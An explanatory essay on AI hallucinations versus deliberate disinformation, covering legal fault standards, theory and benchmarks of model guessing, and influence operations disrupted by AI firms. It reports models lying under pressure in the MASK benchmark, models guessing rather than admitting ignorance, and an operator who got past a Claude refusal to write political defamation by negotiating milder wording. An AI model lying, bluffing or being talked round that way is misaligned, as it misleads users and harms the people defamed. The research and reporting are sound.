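# AI errors and deliberate disinformation: should policy treat them differently?

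## Errors, lies and the standards of fault

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes state things that are false. They compose answers by predicting which word is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be untrue. People can also use these programs to produce falsehoods on purpose, quickly and cheaply. Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, gives an example of each. In an unplanned error, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's bereavement fares. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The calls were traced to a political consultant.

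Governments, courts and companies have to decide whether AI errors and deliberate disinformation call for different rules. Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended when speaking, and it is unclear whose knowledge or intent should count when a program wrote the statement. Lawmakers must also decide who is responsible for the falsehood, and whether that party should have to correct it, pay compensation or a fine, or go to prison.

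### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

The usual vocabulary owes its prominence to a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. Misinformation is false or misleading information that people share without intent to deceive or harm, such as an urban legend. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive or manipulate. Malinformation is genuine information that someone uses as a weapon, for instance by leaking private records to hurt the person they concern. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of the world's laws on false information, credit Wardle and Derakhshan with the framework and set the terms out on a grid of truth against intent:

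| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent or neutral intent | (no special name) | Misinformation |
| Malevolent intent | Malinformation | Disinformation |

The single axis for intent combines knowledge of falsity, intent to deceive and intent to harm, which can occur separately. Take the false sentence "Company X was sued for fraud", about an imaginary firm that nobody has ever sued. Its falsity can be checked against court records, but knowledge and intent depend on the person who posts it. A satirist knows the sentence is false but expects readers to get the joke and does not intend to deceive them. A former employee who tells the lie to explain leaving the firm intends to deceive but may not wish the firm any harm. An angry customer who believes the rumour and repeats it to hurt the firm intends harm but not deception. The customer's post counts as disinformation on the grid because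 it is false and malevolent, but a definition that requires deliberate deception would exclude it.

Abbas and colleagues write that knowing a claim is false does not establish an intention to deceive or to harm. Their dataset has separate codes for people who create falsehoods, people who knowingly share them and people who share them by accident or carelessness. In *Online Influence Campaigns*, a review of research on organised manipulation, Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) infer that harmful intent is likely present when people know that what they share is inaccurate. That inference is fair for someone running a network of fake accounts but poor for a satirist.

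### Why a hallucination fits the grid badly

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact without anyone intending it to be false. By default it counts as misinformation, because it is false and free of malice. In a later essay, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (August 2025), Shao argues that it fits that category poorly. Research on misinformation explains falsehoods by human causes such as cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive, but a model has no beliefs and no aim in communicating. If a person repeats a rumour without malice, we can infer that she believed it and might stop if corrected, but we cannot infer either about a language model from its lack of malice.

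Shao argues that fact-checking and "accuracy nudges", which prompt people to think about whether a post is true, often presuppose a communicator with intentions. Shao adds that critics may be less likely to challenge a hallucinated claim because it often has no identifiable author or agenda.

Shao proposes replacing the two-way split with a ring ordered by how much human agency goes into the falsehood. People have the most control at the bottom, which holds deepfakes made to deceive, honest errors caused by badly written prompts, and falsehoods that result from well-meant constraints. For example, developers' guardrails against stereotypes can lead an image generator to misrepresent the make-up of a population. Hallucinations sit at the top because a person types the prompt but does not choose the false content. The ring has no sharp break, since users who write vague or conflicting prompts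 make hallucination more likely and so play some part in it.

The scheme is conceptual, and Shao calls it provisional. It also uses its central term inconsistently. Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, which plainly includes hallucinations. The essay begins by calling hallucination a distinct form of misinformation but concludes that it is "technically and conceptually different from misinformation". A more serious problem for policy is that the ring describes the moment at which a sentence appears. A company trained the model and released it to the public, and companies do have knowledge and aims. People can have little control over one sentence and still have a good deal of control over how often such sentences appear.

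### The ladder of fault

Lawyers have an older vocabulary for degrees of blame. Fault is the blameworthy state of mind, or the lack of care, that a legal rule requires before it imposes liability. It comes in grades, which form a ladder from the most blameworthy conduct down to none at all. For a speaker who states that Company X was sued for fraud, the rungs are these:

- Intent: the speaker's purpose is to make people believe the falsehood, or to hurt Company X with it.
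- Knowledge: the speaker knows that nobody has sued the firm and states otherwise, whatever the purpose.
- Recklessness: the speaker is aware of a serious risk that the sentence is false and goes ahead anyway.
- Negligence: the speaker fails to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, for example by not looking up the court record.
- Strict liability: the speaker answers for the harm regardless of intent or care.

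Each lower standard of fault requires the injured party to prove less about the other person's state of mind. Negligence compares conduct with an outside standard, and under strict liability state of mind is irrelevant. Actual rules often cover more than one level of fault. The "actual malice" standard in US defamation law, for example, covers both knowledge and recklessness. Legislators have also adopted the lower standards. In the dataset of Abbas and colleagues, 69 instruments apply to unintentional or careless sharers, compared with 185 that apply to knowing ones.

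The top three rungs are hard to apply to machines. In *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of AI risks based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) observe that traditional legal principles presuppose human actors, whose intentions a court can generally identify and judge. A model's output results from interactions among millions of parameters, and nobody can identify an intention in them. To apply these rungs, a court therefore has to look to the people and companies around the model.

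The company behind a chatbot, however, typically knows from the day of release that its model will state some falsehoods. It does not know that a particular statement is false until someone gives it notice, meaning a report that a specific output is false or unlawful. One of the hardest questions in applying the ladder to AI is whether knowing in general that the model will state falsehoods is enough for recklessness, or only for negligence.

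### One sentence, four origins

The claim "Company X was sued for fraud" can reach a reader by several routes, involving up to five parties. The provider is the company that develops the AI system and offers it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own service, in this example a business news site with a chatbot. The user types the request. The source is whoever wrote the material the model draws on, and the sharer passes the result on.

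In the invented case, a user asks the news site's chatbot for a short history of Company X, and the model generates the sentence without a source page. In the planted case, a rival firm has published a web page containing the sentence, and the chatbot finds the page and repeats the sentence. In the commissioned case, a user asks for a post containing the sentence so that they can publish it. In the passed-on case, a reader sees the sentence, believes it and forwards it to colleagues.

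| Case | Provider | Deployer | User | Source | Sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Knows that the model errs, not that it erred here | The same, usually in less detail | Believes the answer | None | None yet |
| Planted | Knows that people plant pages, not that this page is one | The same, usually in less detail | Believes the answer | The rival, who knows the truth and means to deceive | None yet |
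| Commissioned | Knows that some users lie, perhaps not that this one does | The same, usually in less detail | Knows the truth and means to deceive | The user, who supplies the claim | The same user |
| Passed on | As in the case that produced the sentence | As in that case | As in that case | As in that case | Believes the sentence |

In every case the last reader sees the same words and Company X suffers the same kind of damage. The cases differ in whether anyone intended the falsehood or knew of it. Someone lied in the planted and commissioned cases, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, which gives Company X a reason to pursue the provider or the deployer instead. In the invented case nobody intended the falsehood or knew of it, so Company X has a remedy only if the law treats recklessness or negligence as enough, or imposes strict liability. The colleague who forwards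 the sentence in good faith is negligent at worst.

Strictly speaking, a planted falsehood is not a hallucination, because somebody intended it, but it looks much the same from the provider's side. Shao opens with a real example that falls in between. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The provider has done the same thing whether the source of a false page is hostile or joking.

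The level of fault can also change over time. Suppose Company X sends the provider court records showing that the sentence is false. The provider then knows about the error, so if the model keeps generating the sentence, the fault is several levels more serious even though the wording is the same. When a user commissions a falsehood, the wording of the request can have a similar effect. A user who asks for "a fake story" about a lawsuit has disclosed the purpose, while one who asks for a post about Company X's fraud case has not.

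### How risk taxonomies make the split

Researchers who catalogue AI risks mostly sort falsehoods by intent. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. They put "false or misleading information" under misinformation. Disinformation shares a category with surveillance and influence at scale, under malicious actors and misuse. In the March 2026 version of the database, they coded 58% of the entries on false or misleading information as unintentional, 9% as intentional and 32% as unclear. They coded 89% of the entries in the category that includes disinformation as intentional and the rest as unclear.

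*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure. Citing the 2024 version of the repository, it states that AI is the responsible entity in 89% of the false-information entries, "of which 74% is unintentional". It is unclear whether the 74% is a share of the entries attributed to AI or of all entries. If it is a share of those attributed to AI, then unintentional falsehoods caused by AI make up about 66% of the whole category. If it is a share of all entries, they make up 74%. The 58% in the newer version is the better figure to quote because its denominator is clear.

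Both percentages are shares of database entries, each describing a risk from someone's framework, so they don't measure how often AI systems err or how often people use them to lie. The false-information category holds about 3% of the database, a few dozen entries. Coders recorded intent as each document presented it. The split by intent was partly built in, because the category's definition covers systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread incorrect information, and coders put a risk that fitted several categories in the single most relevant one. Even so, they could not determine the intent in about a third of the entries, which is more telling than the split.

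Raman and colleagues draw the same line and exclude deliberate falsehoods from their case study, but they place both kinds of falsehood under one heading, persuasion and manipulation. They also point out that misinformation, unlike risks such as weapons development, arises from a model's foundational capabilities. A bad test result for misinformation may therefore not lead a developer to halt development or deployment, whereas one for a dangerous specialised skill would.

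Musulan and colleagues doubt that the distinction between misinformation and disinformation is of much use to policymakers, and call it "more semantic than substantive". They argue that inaccuracy matters more than intent for limiting the spread of harmful content, but that intent matters for accountability. Ordinary people who unknowingly take part in a campaign should not, they argue, face the same consequences as malicious actors, and policy should concentrate on producers and deliberate spreaders.

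The argument works for a filter that checks posts as they circulate, which is the kind of tool these researchers build. Such a filter would flag the sentence about Company X whoever wrote it. The argument works less well for preventing falsehoods before they circulate, because the remedies depend on the cause. A provider can reduce invented sentences by training the model to decline to answer when it is not confident. Planted pages call for better screening of sources, and commissioned lies call for refusing requests and closing accounts. The review also concerns coordinated campaigns, so there was little reason for it to cover unintentional falsehoods.

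### Intent, scale or verifiability

A law that treats some falsehoods more severely than others needs a test to distinguish them, and three candidates recur. The most familiar is intent. An intent test punishes the rival who planted the page and spares the colleague who forwarded the sentence in good faith, and Musulan and colleagues concede that this is fair. But in the invented case, Company X has lost business over a falsehood that no one intended, and under a rule that requires intent it has no claim against anybody.

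A test of scale would instead depend on how many people a falsehood reaches. A falsehood that millions read can do damage that a remark between two people cannot, and companies able to reach millions can usually afford precautions. But reach is only a rough guide to harm, since Company X could lose its loan over one false answer to one bank officer. Reach is also harder to measure for chatbots, because a service with a vast audience may give each user a different answer, in which case no single falsehood reaches many people.

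A claim is verifiable if available evidence can show it to be true or false. This standard is attractive because nobody has to reconstruct a state of mind. A court file either exists or does not, and the answer is the same for all four versions of the sentence. "Company X is a dishonest firm" is harder to test, and "Company X will be sued" cannot be tested yet. Even factual claims can lack a settled answer. Shao notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic people took preliminary findings for conclusive evidence, and that later research often overturns early results. Someone must also do the verifying, and giving that job to the state is risky. Abbas and colleagues record that courts in India and Mongolia have invalidated measures for determining truth. A test of truth also misses malinformation, since a manipulator who selects and distorts genuine facts may never publish a false sentence.

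## Why language models state falsehoods and how far makers control it

When a chatbot invents a lawsuit against Company X, the error is unintended in the sense that nobody chose the false sentence, which is true of every hallucination. "Unintended" can also mean that nobody could have prevented the sentence with reasonable effort, and whether that is true depends on how the provider built and trained the model. A provider that knows its model will make errors, but not where, is much easier to excuse if the errors were unavoidable.

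### Predicting the next word

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, then picks one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the provider runs the model through an enormous body of text and adjusts it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The resulting base model imitates its training text, which is not labeled as true or false. After "Company X was sued for", the word "fraud" is a likely continuation even if no one ever sued the firm.

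Imitation works well for facts that appear often in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Models do worse on rarer facts, such as Adam Kalai's own birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for that date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

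### A floor under the error rate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model with good statistical properties makes such errors at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of counting the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a body of text belong to people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people who have not come up yet.

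A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays missing from its training text. No pattern connects a person's name with a date, so nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

Kalai and Nachum's 2025 paper extends the result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model on arbitrary facts satisfies

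error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A question about a birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With s at 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the minimum error rate is about 19%. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, which is close to that minimum.

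These limits follow from a more general result by the same authors, that writing true sentences is at least as hard as telling true sentences from false ones. Any model can be used to classify sentences as true or false if we count as true every sentence it gives more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of that classifier on an even mix of true and false sentences. If the classifier does no better than chance on birthdays, it is wrong half the time, and almost every birthday the model generates will be false.

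*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, sets out the main assumptions behind the floor. Facts must be "regular", meaning that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version of the proof allows some variation. False statements must also vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala add an assumption about probabilities to get a bound that does not depend on the size of the training text. Without it, the bound no longer sets a floor once the text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Birthdays meet these conditions well, but lawsuits meet them less well because a firm's industry and history give some hint of whether anyone has sued it.

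Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on language models. Its exact strength varied considerably with the data and with the model's type and capacity, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. The formula is better at predicting which facts a model will get wrong than how many.

The assumption that matters most for policy is calibration, because providers can give it up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would imitate human text very poorly, which is all the theorem requires of a program that never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Companies put the chatbots they sell through a second stage, post-training,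 in which they reward some kinds of answer over others. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and less well calibrated after it. A provider therefore cannot defend an error in a finished product just by citing the theorem.

Some false statements have other causes, and how much control the provider has depends on the cause. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes words as tokens rather than letters, so more facts would not have helped. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counted the letters reliably. Models also repeat errors and conspiracy theories from their training text. Post-training reduces this, according to Kalai and colleagues, and a provider can also choose its training text more carefully.

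### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not confident. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Providers compete on these tests, which gives them a reason to train models that guess.

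A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints it as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) The usual tests have t = 0 and no penalty, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

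| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty (t = 0) | Expected score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The effect on a whole test is large. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others right. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 more right and 36 wrong, and scores 64 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score −44. A leaderboard without penalties ranks the second model higher, even though it stated 36 falsehoods and the first stated none.

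Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests used this kind of right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will help while the main ones reward guessing. They propose adding the penalty and the threshold to the main tests' instructions, to specify how sure a model should be before answering. Giving chatbots a search engine reduces errors but leaves the incentive in place, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

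The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from this incentive, because the paper contains no experiment in which a provider changes the scoring and retrains a model. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's tests is convenient for a provider. A company does not have to train for a leaderboard. It can penalize wrong answers during post-training, whatever the public tests reward.

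### How much current models guess

Measurements of current models suggest that providers have made very different choices. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark designed to penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions tell it to make clear when it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

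The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. In October 2026 the firm moved to a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Four leading models scored as follows on this version.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
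|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The Google figures also appear on the benchmark's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

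A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The results page gives net scores of 48 for Opus 5.5 and 54 for Carbon. If the firm still calculates these as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, then out of every 100 questions Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore gives more right answers but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. That is surely true for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for pub quiz questions.

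The measure has several limits. Many people use chatbots that can search the web, but the test does not allow searching. It asks for short, exact answers in English, mostly on material from English-speaking countries, whereas a libel about Company X is more likely to appear in a long answer to an open question. All errors count the same, however harmful, and some are trivial. For example, the grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when the software version is 1.5.0. The test also does not distinguish a bluff from a sincere mistake, since a model that "believes" a falsehood with high confidence gets the same mark as one that picked a date at random. A model that refused every question would be useless but would get the best possible hallucination rate, zero.

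These limits apply to every model in the table, so they can hardly explain a spread from 4% to 59%. Lack of knowledge does not explain it either. Jackson and colleagues found that, in the 2025 results, GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracy scores, at 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Haiku about 22. Among models whose size was public, the larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

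A provider can also reduce guessing without making its model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Those results are from September and use the older questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate has since risen. Argon, though cautious, tied with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index when it came out, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

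This suggests that guessing is partly a design choice, though the comparison between models is imperfect. Each model's rate is based only on the questions it could not answer, and those tend to be harder for a model that knows more. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a high rate comes from a decision to favour bold answers or is a side effect of training for something else, such as coding. But a provider whose model guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer can no longer argue that nobody knows how to do better, which makes it easier to argue that the provider was negligent.

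Some of the incentives have changed since Kalai and colleagues wrote. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's general index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test and another 5% to a low hallucination rate. With those weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, one more guess will raise its index score only if the guess has more than about a 77% chance of being right. Another knowledge test that counts for 10% of the index still checks only whether the answer matches the correct one.

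### Inaccuracy and dishonesty

An incorrect answer on AA-Omniscience may still match what the model would otherwise give as the truth. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this match, which they call honesty, in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy, meaning whether the output matches the facts.

Their benchmark works in two steps. It first elicits the model's belief about a fact, in other words the answer that the model gives when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. It then puts the model under pressure to state something else and checks whether the new statement contradicts the belief. Since the comparison is between two outputs of the same model, a model can be wrong and honest, or right and dishonest. For Company X, which nobody has sued, there are four possibilities:

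| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sued it | Nobody sued it | Yes | Yes |
| Someone sued it | Someone sued it | No | Yes |
| Nobody sued it | Someone sued it | Yes | No |
| Someone sued it | Nobody sued it | No | No, although the statement is true |

The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, all written or selected by hand. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts make it convenient to lie about a well-known fact. Others give the model facts in private instructions and encourage it to tell the user something different. The rest check whether the model sticks to a falsehood it generated earlier, makes up statistics, continues a draft containing falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request.

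Ren and colleagues found that larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Most leading models of the time did well on existing truthfulness tests but still showed a "substantial propensity" to lie under pressure. Simple interventions in a model's internal activity improved honesty. The results date from March 2025, several generations of models ago, so they are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots would lie under pressure. The finding that a model can be more accurate without being more honest is more likely to still hold, and it means that a provider cannot rely on improving a model's knowledge to make it honest as well.

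The word "lie" fits some of the six situations better than others. A customer-service chatbot that has the true facts in its instructions but tells a customer something else misleads the person it is talking to. A chatbot that writes a false post at a user's request misleads the people who later read the post, not the user. In both cases a person supplied the motive by writing the instructions or the request, and the provider supplied a model that complied. Training can also change whether a model complies, but that is a different task from teaching it to abstain, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

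### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday do not fit anywhere in the table of honest and dishonest answers, because the model gave a different date each time and so had no stable belief to contradict. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that such output is better described as "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log blog post about their paper, quotes Frankfurt's definition. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, but he misleads people into thinking he is trying to get things right.

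Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots cannot care about truth and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They apply the label "bullshit" to true output as well as false, since the same process produces both. They also think the choice of word matters in practice, because policymakers and the public understand a technology partly through the terms used for it. "Hallucination" suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally malfunctions.

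Frankfurt's bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing, and a program with no aims cannot try to do anything. The three philosophers can reply that their argument requires only indifference to truth. But indifference is a doubtful description of some current models. A system indifferent to truth should answer about as readily when it lacks the facts as when it has them. Of the questions that Gemini 4 Argon did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 4%, so its behaviour must depend on something that tracks whether it has the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals about accuracy and uncertainty in models' internal activity. The philosophers' argument fits a base model much better, because a base model's training rewards only resemblance to existing text.

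Tracking the truth seems different from caring about it, just as a thermostat tracks the temperature without caring whether anyone is cold. But if no program can care about truth, the argument is less useful for assigning blame, because the indifference that deserves blame has to be the provider's. A company shows how much it cares by whether it measures false answers, what it rewards in training and how many errors it accepts so that its chatbot always has an answer. A provider that knows its model guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer, and releases it without trying to reduce the guessing, is closer to recklessness than one that has tried and still has a few errors.

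## Influence operations and the platform rules against them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion by deceptive means, often with fake accounts or outlets. Such deception is deliberate, but operators rarely confess, so the companies that remove these operations infer intent from what the operators do. Reports from 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describe this process in some detail.

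### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its main product is an index that ranks nearly 200 countries by their "true sovereignty". Russia comes fourth, behind the United States, China and Switzerland, according to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026). On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and "very likely originated in Russia".

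OpenAI began its investigation with some AI-generated social media posts, then widened it. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so they connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They asked ChatGPT for comments, mostly in English, and told it to remove any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, others from apparently ordinary users who did little except share its articles.

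OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT did not write the site's articles. One copy came from the Migration Policy Institute, a real think tank, but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute describes its library as having "full source attribution". A Czech vice rector on its list of experts told Šlerka that he had nothing to do with it. Much of the site was therefore genuine scholarship, and a fact-checker could have found little to correct in the text, but the site deceived readers about who had written the articles and who was publishing them.

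OpenAI passed its findings to Meta. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) records that the company removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertising, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. It had used AI to make profile photos of invented analysts and journalists, and videos in which they spoke to the camera.

About 200 accounts followed the Pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation has spread. Category Three means it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Follower counts may understate its reach, since Šlerka found that the index and several of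 the institute's studies had made their way into reputable media and academic texts.

The bans cut off some of the institute's publicity but did not shut it down. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's website was still publishing about a week after OpenAI's announcement. The institute issued a heated statement disputing press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

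### Seventy newsrooms with one owner

Some operators sell influence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that used the company's Claude models to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites. Anthropic traced the account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites, which had fake journalists, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Their politics varied, apparently depending on who was paying, though Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were.

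The agency had automated most of the work. Each prompt specified a fixed format, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result directly and the site would rise in search rankings. High rankings may also make chatbots more likely to pick up such articles, as with the pro-Russian Pravda network. Sometimes the agency had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and its staff can't have believed both versions.

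The evidence of coordination came mostly from timing and infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The agency had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and hosted them all on one deployment. More than 250 fake accounts on X, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles.

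Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, and published identifying details so that other companies could act. It rated the operation Category Two, with no evidence that it had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption, but its report covers disruptions between December 2025 and August 2026. If this one took place in that period, the ban came at least eleven weeks after the articles that revealed the network.

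### Inferring intent from behaviour

Most of these clues have innocent explanations on their own. People use VPNs for privacy, and newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other. It is much harder to explain why 70 supposedly independent newsrooms would share a server, list journalists who do not exist and attract hundreds of commenters, most of whom joined X in the same two months.

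AI companies also have evidence that social networks lack, because they can see the instructions users give their models. A user who asks a model to hide that the writer is Russian comes close to stating an intent to deceive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who uploaded their own work reports to ChatGPT, including advice on keeping fake Facebook accounts from being caught. Anthropic found that Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers named their employers in conversation with Claude.

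Operators can learn to be more discreet after a refusal. In a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result. This tactic can easily get around a filter that checks requests one at a time, which is a good reason to look at an account's behaviour over weeks.

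Social networks have access to accounts and posts rather than prompts, so they base their rules on those. In 2019 Camille François, a researcher on online manipulation, divided the problem into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. A company can ban someone on any of these grounds. Meta's rule on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" concerns how people operate. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* defines this behaviour as sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Meta removes the fake accounts, Pages and groups involved. If operators have infiltrated a real community, it may remove only the operators.

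Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, reported that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks under the policy in a year. Meta has since dropped a condition from its definition. Earlier versions, preserved in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta still needs evidence that people are lying about who they are, but it no longer has to show what they want the public to believe or why.

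This means Meta doesn't have to decide whether France really is losing its sovereignty, and it can act against operations that spread true information. One Russian network promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while running surveys on whether Americans viewed him favourably. The rule applies regardless of which side the operators support. In the same report, Meta said it had removed a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that argued for supporting Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence.

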